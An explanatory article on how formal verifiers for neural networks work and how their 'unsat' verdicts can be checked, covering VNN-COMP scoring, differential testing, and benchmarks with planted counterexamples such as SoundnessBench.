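# The reliability of formal verification tools for neural networks

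## What a neural network verifier does and why its answers are hard to check

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a stated property of a neural network for all inputs in a given region. Testing shows only how the network behaves on the inputs tried. Engineers can often work out how conventional software will handle other inputs by reading its code, but nobody can read a trained network that way, because its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights. A change to an image too small for a person to notice can change how the network classifies it. A verifier's proof, if correct, covers every input in the region, and engineers sometimes use such a proof to support part of a safety argument (a structured case, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use).

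Neural network verification is a young field. Specialised tools had handled only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons before *Reluplex*, by Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), verified networks with 300. Nine years later, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), listed an image classifier with 138 million parameters among the test problems. Methods for checking the verifiers themselves have developed more slowly.

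### The problem, stated exactly

Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, give the problem its usual form. A network N turns a list of input numbers x into a list of output numbers N(x). A specification has two parts, a condition φ on the inputs and a condition ψ on the outputs, and the property to prove is:

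*for all x: if x satisfies φ, then N(x) satisfies ψ.*

Verifiers work on the negation. They look for a counterexample, meaning an input inside the region whose output breaks the rule:

*there is an x such that x satisfies φ and N(x) does not satisfy ψ.*

The verdicts refer to this second formula and use terms from logic solvers. "Sat", short for satisfiable, means that a counterexample exists and the property fails. "Unsat" means that none exists, so the property holds. A verifier that reaches neither answer returns "unknown" or runs out of time. The names confuse newcomers because "unsat" sounds negative but is the reassuring verdict.

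The most common property is robustness. For an image x₀ that a network correctly assigns to class t, and a small number ε, the input condition allows every image whose colour values each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. The output condition requires the score for class t to stay above the score for every other class. One of the competition's problem sets uses colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each input has 3,072 numbers. It sets ε to 1/255, which is one step on the usual brightness scale. Even if each value could only go down one step, stay the same or go up one step, there would be up to 3^3072 images to try, a number with 1,466 digits.

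The other standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its advice originally came from a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which its developers explored replacing with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, the angle at which it lies, its relative heading, and the two speeds. It returns a score for each of "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the lowest score determines the advice. Katz and colleagues specified ten properties for these networks. The third covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, pointing almost straight back at the aircraft, with both machines flying faster than 950 feet per second. In the horizontal plane, the two are less than a second from meeting. The property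 requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, returned "unsat" on all 42 networks on which they tested this property.

### A network small enough to verify by hand

Most verified networks use the ReLU function, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one by 0. Consider a network with one input x, two ReLU neurons and one output:

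*y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1.*

The property to prove is that y stays below 1.5.

Bound propagation computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on each neuron's value, layer by layer. Since x and −x both lie in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie in [0, 1]. Adding these limits puts y in [0, 2]. The limits are correct, but they don't settle the question because 2 is more than 1.5. For y to reach 2, both neurons would have to equal 1 together, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once. Simple intervals don't rule this out because they don't record that the two neurons share an input.

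The verifier can now split the region at x = 0. On the left half, the first neuron is always 0 and the second lies in [0, 1], so y lies in [0, 1]. On the right half, the second neuron is always 0 and the first lies in [0, 1], so y again lies in [0, 1]. The two halves cover the whole region and y stays below 1.5 on both, which proves the property. Branch and bound applies this method systematically. The verifier computes bounds, splits the problem into smaller cases wherever the bounds are inconclusive, and repeats until the bounds settle every case. It can split the input region, as here, or split on a single ReLU, treating "active" (positive input) and "inactive" as separate cases. In this small network, the two kinds of split are equivalent.

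Better bounds can sometimes make the split unnecessary. Between −1 and 1 the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2 that joins its endpoints. Using that line for both neurons gives

*y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.*

The x cancels and the property follows immediately. Linear bound propagation works this way, carrying bounds as linear functions instead of numbers. The strongest tools of 2026 combine it with branch and bound on graphics processors. In a deep network, the terms cancel only partially and the bounds get looser from layer to layer, so splitting is still necessary.

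Splitting can be slow because n undecided ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive states. Katz and colleagues proved the general problem NP-complete, so as far as anyone knows, every method will be impractically slow on some networks. The search is smaller in practice because good bounds fix many neurons without a split. On the first ACAS Xu property, Reluplex settled 41 of the 45 networks and timed out on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total, though the deepest nesting of splits averaged only 47 in networks with 300 ReLUs.

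### Soundness, completeness and the older solvers

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every property that holds. Interval bounds without splitting are sound because they never give a false limit on y, but incomplete because they cannot prove that y stays below 1.5. Splitting makes the method complete for ReLU networks, because fixing every ReLU as active or inactive leaves only linear problems, which standard methods decide exactly. Soundness matters far more for a safety argument, because a program that answered "unsat" to every question would be complete by this definition, but its answers would give no evidence that a property holds.

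The terms "sound" and "complete" apply more readily to an algorithm than to the program that implements it. Katz and colleagues proved the rules of Reluplex sound and complete, but warned that their implementation did not guarantee soundness because it used rounded arithmetic for speed. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) notes more generally that bugs can make a verifier unsound even when the theory behind it is correct. Some tools do not aim at soundness at all. SobolBox, a 2026 competition entrant, samples a network's outputs, looks for the extremes, and returns "unsat" if the extremes it found satisfy the property. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound, though they appear in the results file like any other "unsat".

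Two families of general-purpose solver, both older than neural network verification, handle the same problem by writing the network as constraints. For a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, each ReLU becomes an if-then-else statement. A logic engine picks branches, and a second component checks whether the arithmetic of those branches is consistent. For a mixed-integer programming (MIP) solver, each ReLU gets a switch that can only be 0 or 1. When the switch is on, the neuron's output must equal its input. When it is off, the output must be 0 and the input no greater than 0. The two-neuron network has four switch settings. If both switches are on or both are off, x must be 0, so y is 0. If only one is on, y is the distance of x from 0, which is at most 1. No setting allows y to reach 1.5, so the answer is "unsat".

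Such solvers performed poorly on real networks when used off the shelf. Katz and colleagues gave eight simple ACAS Xu queries, with a four-hour limit, to four SMT solvers and to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. Two of the SMT solvers solved two queries each, the other two solved none, and Gurobi solved three. Reluplex, an SMT method built around ReLUs, solved all eight. It lets a neuron's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU function while it adjusts their values, and splits on that neuron only after several repairs have failed to hold.

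### The tools, the file formats and the competition

Current verifiers combine these techniques in different ways. α,β-CROWN, from a team now led at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, and uses MIP for some smaller networks. It won the competition in 2021, 2022 and 2026. Marabou, the SMT-based successor to Reluplex, did not compete in 2026. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, uses the search strategy of modern logic solvers, learning a rule from each dead end that lets it skip later cases. It uses computed bounds to recognise the dead ends.

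The other relevant tools enclose every value the neurons could take in a geometric shape, which they pass through the network. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, and CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, mainly use zonotopes, which are symmetric, many-sided shapes that preserve some of the relations between neurons. Two American tools, nnenum from Stony Brook University and NNV from Vanderbilt University, use star sets, which are more flexible shapes defined by linear constraints. All four tools can refine their answers when the first enclosure is too loose, for instance by splitting.

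A verifier normally reads two files. ONNX, a general exchange format for trained models, holds the network. VNN-LIB holds the specification, written as the description of a counterexample. In the original version of VNN-LIB, where X marks inputs and Y marks outputs, the heart of the file for the two-neuron network would be:

```
(assert (<= -1.0 X0))
(assert (<= X0 1.0))
(assert (>= Y0 1.5))
```

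Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the query format, had no formal syntax, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that solver developers ended up with mutually incompatible variants. Version 2.0 adds a grammar, types and a precise meaning for each query. ONNX, the network format, still has no formal semantics, so the function that a network file represents has no official mathematical definition.

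VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In 2026 the organisers ran thirteen tools on rented machines. The problem sets held 3,618 instances, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct verdict and lost 150 for an incorrect one. The organisers therefore had to decide which verdicts were correct, which is hard for half of the possible answers.

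### Why "unsat" is the harder verdict to check

A "sat" verdict comes with a counterexample. Anyone can check it by confirming that the input lies inside the region and running the network to see whether the output violates the property. A counterexample that passes this check is valid even if the verifier has bugs, except in borderline cases where rounding could change the result. For example, the eighth property tested by Katz and colleagues requires the network to either repeat its last advice or give the all-clear when that advice was "weak left" and the intruder is far above or below. Reluplex found an input on which the network did neither. The discrepancy matched one already seen in simulations, and the team planned to retrain the network.

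A verifier normally gives no evidence for an "unsat" verdict. On the main set of problems in 2026, α,β-CROWN returned 1,182 "sat" verdicts and 1,982 "unsat" verdicts, so well over half of its answers came with no input to replay. This is partly a matter of custom, since a verifier could record its steps, and partly because the proofs can be long. A counterexample is never longer than one input to the network, whereas a proof that none exists may have to account for every case the verifier split off. That means two cases for the two-neuron network, but it meant about 37,000 splits per network for the first ACAS Xu property. Because the problem is NP-complete, if every true "unsat" had a short, quickly checkable proof, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most theorists doubt.

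Failing to find a counterexample is a poor substitute for proving that none exists, as Brix and colleagues stress. Suppose a few extra neurons gave the two-neuron network a spike that lifted y above 1.5 only where x lies between 0.3000 and 0.3001. A thousand random tests would miss it about 95 times in 100. Attacks that follow the slope of the output do no better unless they start on the spike, because the slope elsewhere doesn't indicate where the spike is. Searching is harder still for image networks, which have thousands of inputs instead of one.

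Software testers faced this problem long before anyone verified a neural network. Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, calls programs "non-testable" when nobody has a practical way to tell whether an output is right, which includes programs people write because they do not know the answer. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, survey the decades of work that followed. They define a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test, and the oracle problem as the difficulty of testing a program when nobody knows the right answer. As a yardstick, they posit a "ground truth" oracle that is always right, but add that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. Real oracles may be partial, judging some behaviours but not others.

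Replaying a counterexample is a partial oracle because it can check "sat" verdicts but not "unsat" ones. To check an "unsat" directly, a tester would already need to know whether the property holds for every input in the region, which is what the verifier is meant to determine. A false "unsat" is also the more serious error, since it can lead engineers to install a faulty network in an aircraft believing it has been proved correct, whereas a false "sat" wastes a few hours of an engineer's time.

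In the 2023 competition, one set of problems concerned vision transformers, an image-processing architecture that is hard to verify. Its proposers had removed the instances for which an attack found a counterexample, and none of the participants found any others. Marabou reported every property in the set as proved, but according to Zhou and colleagues, these results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver. Many of the properties may well be true, but Marabou had not proved them, and no counterexample was available to expose the fault. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) observes that when no tool refutes a property, the competition treats it as true on the assumption that the verifiers are sound. That rule is workable for scoring a contest, but a safety engineer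 would want to establish that the verifiers are sound.

Researchers have proposed four ways of making up for the missing evidence. The most common is to run several verifiers on the same network and specification and treat disagreement as a sign of a bug. The second, used by Troxell and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, is to build problems with known answers and see which verifiers get them wrong. The third is to require every "unsat" to come with a proof certificate, a record of why the verdict holds that a small separate program can check. The fourth is to verify the program that actually runs, including its rounding, on the view that proofs about an idealised network with exact arithmetic are not enough. Much of the argument for this comes from *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025).

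## The case for comparing the answers of several verifiers

Differential testing is a software testing method that compares several programs' answers to the same input. If one verifier returns "sat" for a network and specification and another returns "unsat", at least one of them is probably wrong, and an engineer can tell this without knowing whether the property holds.

Supporters of the method argue that there is no particular reason for verifiers that work differently to share a bug. For example, a verifier that passes star sets through a network shares little code with one that hands a mixed-integer program to a commercial solver. A false "unsat" goes unnoticed only if both tools fail on the same problem. Engineers can also compare verifiers on the network they plan to install, which a verifier could mishandle even after passing every test on specially built networks. They need only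 a second tool that reads the same two files. Comparison also tests the whole program, including the file reader and any external solver, while a soundness proof on paper covers only the algorithm.

For example, *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) reproduces the log for the second ACAS Xu property on one of the 45 networks. Five tools proved the property in 6.4 to 64.8 seconds. nnenum used star sets, Venus used mixed-integer programming, VeriNet used a symbolic form of interval bounds, and α,β-CROWN and OVAL used branch and bound on linear bounds. Six others ran out of time, including DNNF, which only searches for counterexamples. If the property is false, all five tools that proved it made the same mistake. These tools were not wholly independent, since Venus and VeriNet came from one group at Imperial College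 London and OVAL relied partly on a bounding method from the α,β-CROWN team. Even so, at least three quite different proofs support the property.

For most of the competition's problems, answers from at least two verifiers are available. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main part of the 2026 competition, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108, so both settled at least 2,899 of the same instances. New verifiers have also become easier to build. Two developers at Stony Brook University wrote Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

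### Evidence from C compilers

The best evidence for differential testing comes from compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe Csmith, a tool they built to generate random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a number computed from the final values of its variables. The team compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. Csmith had to avoid constructs whose result the C language leaves open, because two correct compilers may treat them differently. Over three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code for some valid programs without warning.

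With three or more compilers, the team could take the majority's checksum as correct. They reported that they had never seen a majority be wrong, or even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They attributed this to most bugs being in code that works on a compiler's internal representation of the program, which differs greatly from one compiler to another. They acknowledged that their method would not detect a mistake that every compiler made in the same way.

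This record only partly carries over to verifiers, because their verdicts contain less information to compare. A checksum can take billions of values, so two compilers with unrelated bugs will almost never produce the same wrong one. A verifier that reaches a conclusion has only two possible answers. If two verifiers miss a counterexample because of unrelated bugs, both return "unsat", just as two correct tools would agree with each other.

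### DeepGalaxy

In *DeepGalaxy*, Xie and Zhang (2022) applied the method to three verifiers: Marabou; ERAN, a tool from ETH Zurich that encloses neuron values in geometric shapes; and Neurify, which refines interval bounds with linear ones. DeepGalaxy makes new test cases by altering either the network or the specification. It started from a robustness property with ε = 0.1 and a small classifier of handwritten digits with three hidden layers of 50 neurons.

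Five rules alter the network:

- add random noise to the weights, with a standard deviation of 0.5
- shuffle the incoming weights of one neuron
- set a neuron's outgoing weights to zero, so that it has no effect on the next layer
- flip the sign of a neuron's value before the activation function
- swap two neurons within a layer

Four more rules alter the specification by increasing a constant by a random amount, decreasing it by a random amount, removing a constant or swapping two. Xie and Zhang's example changes ε from 0.1 to 0.15. Such changes can make a true property false or a false one true, and nobody knows in advance whether they have. DeepGalaxy therefore has no expected answer to check the tools against and must compare them with each other.

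DeepGalaxy picks the next case to alter at random from the pool, always takes the newest, or randomly mixes the two methods. Always taking the newest moves the tests further from the original network, while random choice keeps returning to earlier cases. If the verifiers agree on an altered case, DeepGalaxy adds it to the pool. It reports a bug if one verifier differs from the others or if there is a crash.

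Xie and Zhang found five bugs: two in Marabou, two in ERAN and one in Neurify. A round of testing took 39.6 seconds on average. ERAN's developers confirmed both of its bugs and fixed one, while the other three reports were unconfirmed at publication. This evidence is useful but modest, because Xie and Zhang do not separate crashes from wrong verdicts, and the five bugs may include few false "unsat" verdicts or none. As they note, ERAN also trades completeness for speed, so it can fail to settle a problem that another tool settles. Anyone who compares verifiers has to exclude such cases when counting disagreements, because the two tools have not given contradictory answers.

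### How the competition settled disagreements

DeepGalaxy was meant to find bugs, so it could report a disagreement and leave the rest to the developers. The organisers of VNN-COMP had to decide which verdicts were correct. In 2021 an incorrect verdict lost a tool 100 points and a correct one earned it 10, but tools did not have to supply a counterexample with a "sat" verdict, so the organisers had to judge from the verdicts alone. They considered two rules. Majority voting treats the most common verdict as true. "Odd one out" treats a verdict as incorrect only if a single tool differs from all the others. Under this second rule, the instance doesn't count if several tools share the minority verdict, or if only two tools finish and they differ.

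| Verdicts | Majority voting | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|
| four "unsat", one "sat" | the "sat" is incorrect | the "sat" is incorrect |
| three "unsat", two "sat" | both "sat" verdicts are incorrect | no penalty |
| one "unsat", one "sat" | no majority | no penalty |

The choice could affect third place. With a single correction for start-up time, OVAL had 582.0 points and ERAN had 581.1. Each problem set contributed up to 100 points, scaled to the best tool's result. On that scale, one penalty lowered either tool's total by at least five points, so a single reclassified verdict was enough to swap them. A second correction, which measured ERAN's start-up time separately for its two hardware modes, put ERAN ahead, 643.4 to 581.8. Bak and colleagues gave both tools third place.

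They also admitted that both rules were imperfect and that the outvoted tool may have been right. Suppose that the only counterexamples lie in a tiny corner of the region, and that one tool finds them while four others miss them. Either rule would penalise the one tool with the correct answer. (In their later review of the first three competitions, Brix and colleagues describe the 2021 rule simply as a majority vote, but the published scores for each problem set used odd one out.)

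*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) settled disagreements between tools by requiring a counterexample from any tool that returned "sat". If the tool produced a valid one, it was right and every tool that had returned "unsat" was wrong, however many there were. If it did not, it received the 100-point penalty itself. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) raised the penalty to 150 points, where it has stayed. A tool now needs fifteen correct verdicts to offset one wrong one. On one set of problems in 2023, NNV gained 230 points for 23 proofs and lost 4,050 for 27 verdicts that counted as incorrect.

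The new rule soon exposed errors in CGDTest, a tool that uses gradient descent to look for inputs that meet given constraints. It often returned "unsat" for properties that other tools had refuted with a counterexample. In 2023 the competition's checks caught a different kind of fault in another tool, NeuralSAT. All of its penalties came from misread constraints in one set of problems about database systems. A proof that NeuralSAT's search method was sound would not have revealed this, because the method may have correctly solved the misread problems.

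The rule sometimes penalizes correct verdicts. In 2022 α,β-CROWN was penalized for a correct "sat" because the competition version had not saved the counterexample. In 2026 a late bug in Agate, an unfinished tool by a single developer, corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out, which contributed to its final score of zero. An "incorrect result" in the competition's tables can therefore mean that the verdict was wrong or that the counterexample for a correct verdict was missing or invalid.

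### Counterexamples near the boundary

Replaying a counterexample is not always straightforward. Each counterexample file should have contained an input and the network's output for it. In 2023, some outputs were missing, and others differed from what the organisers obtained with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running ONNX networks. The organisers discarded the submitted outputs and used their own.

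Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found that the same input could produce different outputs on different hardware. The cause was floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so its results depend on the precision and the order of operations. A counterexample could therefore violate the specification on the machine where the verifier found it but satisfy it on the organisers' machine.

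Kaulen and colleagues published two rankings based on the same answers from the tools. One accepted a counterexample only if the violation reappeared exactly, and the other allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. More counterexamples were accepted with the tolerance, so 433 "unsat" verdicts that had been scored as correct were scored as incorrect. SobolBox, the sampling tool, gave 382 of them. NNV and nnenum also swapped fifth and sixth place. Some of the 433 verdicts may well have been true, since a counterexample accepted only with the tolerance can fall just short of violating the property.

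Ladner and colleagues changed the check for 2026, and the two-neuron network from earlier illustrates why. Its output y is the distance of x from 0, and x lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the property is that y stays below 1.0000005. The property holds, because y never exceeds 1, so a verifier that returns "unsat" is correct. Now suppose the check accepts inputs up to 10⁻⁶ outside the region. A second verifier can return "sat" and submit x = 1.000001, which gives y = 1.000001 and is accepted as a counterexample. Its verdict is also correct, but for a slightly different problem, because the tolerance has enlarged the region. Since an accepted counterexample decides a disagreement, the verifier with the valid proof could lose 150 points.

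The 2026 check works in four steps:

1. The input must lie inside the original region, with no tolerance at all.
2. The organisers run the network on that input with fixed software (ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, ONNX 1.21.0 and Python 3.12), using the main processor of the machine type that the team chose.
3. If the resulting output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and counts against every "unsat" on that instance.
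4. If the output comes within 10⁻⁴ of a violation, the counterexample goes into a separate class, "correct with tolerance". The tool takes no penalty, but the organisers cannot use its counterexample to penalise an "unsat".

The organisers describe the scoring of this last class inconsistently, saying in one sentence that only exact violations earn the regular score and in another that the class earns full points.

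The separate class protects tools whose counterexamples only just violate the property. Suppose the property is that y stays below 1. Then x = 1, where y is exactly 1, is a genuine counterexample. The two-neuron network computes this output without error, but a deep network with the same true output might return 0.99999994, the next lower number in single-precision arithmetic, and a strict check would then reject a correct "sat".

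In such borderline cases, two tools can still give contradictory verdicts without either being penalized, but neither verdict now counts against the other. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. Their reference run is a rounded computation, so using the same software each time makes the outcome repeatable but doesn't establish what the network would output in exact arithmetic. In differential testing generally, a disagreement very close to the boundary may therefore come from rounding rather than from a programming error in either tool.

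### What agreement leaves unchecked

All of these rules apply only when verdicts conflict, so a tool earns points for any "unsat" that no other tool refutes. Brix and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a program could immediately return "unsat" for every problem in a set without "sat" instances, and nobody could demonstrate that it was unsound.

CGDTest came close to this in 2022. After penalties, it still had credit for 304 "unsat" verdicts that no other tool had refuted, and it finished fifth of eleven, two places ahead of Marabou. Many of those verdicts were probably true, but CGDTest had not proved any of them, since it searched by gradient descent.

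Marabou's unsound results on vision transformers in 2023 went undetected in the same way. Marabou does not appear in that year's table of incorrect results, and it kept second place. In the 2023 report, Brix and colleagues credit the discovery to the rival team behind α,β-CROWN. The external solver, Gurobi, could report that a problem had no solution when counterexamples should have existed. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) repeated the notice a year later in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, when Marabou's developers were still investigating the problem.

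Comparison also requires a second tool to finish, which is least likely on the hardest problems. The leading tools have converged on similar methods, and some have shared a fault in average pooling, so they are more likely to be wrong together than if their errors were independent.

Defenders of comparison can fairly reply that a competition has to score whatever tools enter, but an engineer can choose which ones to use. Requiring "unsat" from two complete verifiers of different families, and ignoring tools that only sample, rules out the easiest ways for the tools to be wrong together. Some tools, such as NNV, also search for counterexamples before they attempt a proof, so an unrefuted "unsat" has withstood some real attempts to disprove it. Brix and colleagues, who drew attention to the gap, nevertheless considered big soundness bugs rare.

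An engineer can also run the tools on more than one query. DeepGalaxy's method of changing a constant works on any network, including the one the engineer needs to verify. The engineer raises ε step by step until some tool finds a counterexample. That input remains a counterexample for every larger ε, so a tool that returns "unsat" at any of those values is faulty, and its verdict at the original ε loses most of its value. Two faulty tools are less likely to go wrong at the same value of ε than to give the same yes-or-no answer, so this method recovers some of the advantage that compiler checksums get from having many possible values.

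This works well against tools that are often wrong, but it may miss a rare fault that appears only in long, difficult proofs. Once ε is large enough for counterexamples to be easy to find, a tool that searches for them first will return one and stop, so the code that builds the proof may never run. The engineer then learns that the search works, but very little about the code that produced the original "unsat". To check "unsat" answers, Kaulen and colleagues also considered methods other than comparing verifiers. They proposed to explore using an instance's correct answer as the ground truth where it is known in advance, and their longer-term goal is to require a proof with every "unsat".

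## The case for testing verifiers on problems with known answers

Some researchers argue that verifiers should be tested on problems whose answers are known in advance, because agreement between verifiers does not guarantee that an answer is right. Their main example is the set of vision transformers from the 2023 competition, where the scoring rules counted Marabou's unsound proofs as correct. A few problems with counterexamples already known to the organisers would probably have exposed the fault.

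The fault arose somewhere between Marabou and the optimiser Gurobi. In an ordinary ReLU network, each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, so everything except the ReLUs is linear. A transformer also multiplies computed values by each other, which produces quadratic constraints, and applies softmax, which uses exponentials to turn scores into proportions. According to Brix and colleagues, Marabou first computed linear bounds for transformers, then passed the problem to Gurobi. Marabou's developers later suspected the interaction with Gurobi's engine for quadratic problems, but Zhou and colleagues report that the specific cause remains unknown.

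The transformer problems are still in the competition. The α,β-CROWN team proposed them after removing the easy proofs and the images with known counterexamples, and it now warns that the set may not reveal unsound verifiers. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues credited ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, with "unsat" on all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN came second with 123. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the lack of a counterexample is weak evidence of that, because nobody refuted Marabou's proofs in 2023 either.

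### Planting a counterexample and hiding it

For SoundnessBench, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, Zhou and colleagues trained networks to contain a counterexample at a point they had chosen. If a verifier returns "unsat" on such a problem, meaning that no counterexample exists, the planted point proves it wrong without a second verifier.

The counterexample also has to be hard to find, or a verifier that searches for one first will return "sat" without attempting a proof.

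For each network, the team generated 20 synthetic inputs, each a list of 10, 25 or 75 random numbers between −1 and 1 with a random label, 0 or 1. Each input is surrounded by a region in which every number may change by up to ε, which is 0.2 or 0.5. In ten of the regions, the team picked a point to turn into a counterexample, moving every number up or down by at least 98% of ε. The point is therefore close to a corner of the region, and a region for a list of 75 numbers has 2⁷⁵ corners, or about 4 × 10²². The other ten regions have no planted point, so a developer can't assume that "sat" is always right.

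Training minimises the sum of two losses that work against each other. The first makes the network misclassify the planted point x′. If f_t is the score of the correct class and f_w the score of the chosen wrong class, the loss is

*max(0, f_t(x′) − f_w(x′) + 0.01).*

The paper prints the first score at the centre of the region, but whether x′ is a counterexample depends on both scores at x′. Suppose the correct class scores 2.000 and the wrong class 1.995. The loss is then 0.015, and training raises the wrong class's score. Once the wrong class leads by 0.01, the loss is zero and no longer raises that score. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has no such stopping point, and Zhou and colleagues found that a large lead makes the counterexample easier to attack. They tested four configurations of a small convolutional network with and without the margin. On average, between 5.8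 and 10 of every ten planted counterexamples stayed hidden with the margin, compared with at most 1.2 without it.

The second loss makes the network robust everywhere else. In each pass over the data, an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from random points in the region and follows the slope of the output towards a misclassification. Training then corrects the network on the worst input the attack found. This is standard adversarial training, which failed on its own because correcting the newest input tended to undo earlier corrections. The team therefore kept the inputs from the last 300 passes and trained on all of them together. When they kept inputs from only the last one or ten passes, no counterexample stayed hidden in any of the four configurations.

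After 5,000 passes, the team attacked the finished networks much harder, running PGD from 1,000 starting points for 5,000 steps each, then AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. They dropped every planted problem on which an attack succeeded, which left 206 of the 260 counterexamples planted in 26 networks. The networks cover nine designs, including fully connected networks, convolutional networks and small vision transformers. Most use ReLU, and a few use the smooth functions sigmoid and tanh.

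### What SoundnessBench found

Zhou and colleagues gave each verifier 100 seconds per problem. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT in two modes each, splitting either the input region or individual neurons. They also ran PyRAT and the versions of Marabou from the 2023 and 2024 competitions.

Marabou 2023 returned "unsat" on 19 of the 20 transformer problems with a planted counterexample, and on all ten for one of the two tanh networks. All 29 proofs are false. The transformer results confirm that the competition version was unsound on this kind of network, which the 2023 scores could not show. The suspicion about quadratic problems explains the tanh results less well, because a tanh network doesn't multiply computed values by each other. Marabou 2024 gave no false proofs, but it did not support transformers. The benchmark also exposed a fault in average pooling that affected both α,β-CROWN and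 NeuralSAT.

The tools gave no false proofs in all other cases, including all 16 networks that combine ReLUs with only fully connected or convolutional layers, the kind verifiers handle best. PyRAT gave no false proofs on any network it could run. Zhou and colleagues consider this unsurprising, because well-developed verifiers are sound in most cases.

The tools may also have run out of time. A verifier that never finishes never gives a false proof, and the problems without planted counterexamples show how often this may have happened. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT proved none of these problems on the tanh networks, and α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved none on the transformers. The absence of false proofs from those tools on those networks is therefore almost no evidence of soundness. On the ReLU networks with one convolutional layer, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved between 35% and 47.5% of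 these problems, depending on the mode, so the absence of false proofs there is better evidence.

An experiment in the paper's appendix supports the same conclusion. The team put deliberate bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and measured how large each bug had to be before SoundnessBench caught it. One bug shrank the region and the bounds on the neurons by a given fraction, and it produced a false proof only once that fraction reached 26% to 50%, depending on the tool and the network. The other bug discarded a random share of the new cases at each round of splitting, and that share had to reach 38% to 45% to produce a false proof.

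These thresholds are much higher than the test's logic would suggest. Shrinking the region by 3% leaves the planted point outside it, because that point lies at least 98% of the way to the edge in every input. With the other bug, a verifier that discards a third of its new cases has less than a 2% chance of still having the case that contains the counterexample after ten splits. In both situations, the verifier loses the counterexample long before it gives a false proof. This is probably because it must also settle all the remaining cases before returning "unsat", and on these networks it rarely does so within 100 seconds unless the bug removes a large part of the work. Zhou and colleagues present the experiment as evidence that the benchmark works, but it shows this only for large bugs.

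### Turning a logical formula into a network

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester created the SAT ReLU problem set from logical formulas. According to Kaulen and colleagues, Manino generates a random formula whose satisfiability is known, then converts it into a ReLU network that has a counterexample exactly when some assignment of true and false to the formula's variables makes it true. Ordinary logic solvers can easily determine whether formulas of this size are satisfiable, so the right answer need not depend on any neural network verifier.

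Take the formula "(a or b) and (not a or not b)", which is true when exactly one of a and b is true. The network has an input for each variable, ranging from 0 (false) to 1 (true). It has one hidden neuron for each clause, two for each variable, and two outputs. The following weights fit that layout:

*y₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) − ReLU(a + b − 1)*

*y₂ = ReLU(a) − 2 ReLU(a − ½) + ReLU(b) − 2 ReLU(b − ½)*

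The first ReLU in y₁ equals 1 when a and b are both 0, which violates the clause "a or b". The second equals 1 when both are 1, which violates the other clause. The output y₁ therefore reaches 1 only if both clauses hold. The output y₂ is 0 only when both inputs are exactly 0 or 1 (false or true), because the part for a rises from 0 at a = 0 to ½ at a = ½ and falls back to 0 at a = 1, and the part for b does the same.

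The specification defines a counterexample as an input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. At a = 1 and b = 0, y₁ is 1 and y₂ is 0, so the correct verdict is "sat". A verifier that wrongly excluded both this corner of the region and the opposite one would return a false "unsat".

Adding the clauses "a or not b" and "not a or b" makes the formula unsatisfiable, because each of the four possible assignments breaks one clause. The new clauses subtract ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a − b) from y₁, which now reaches 1 only at a = b = ½. At that point y₂ equals 1, which violates the condition on y₂, so the correct verdict is "unsat". A verifier that ignored this condition would return a false "sat".

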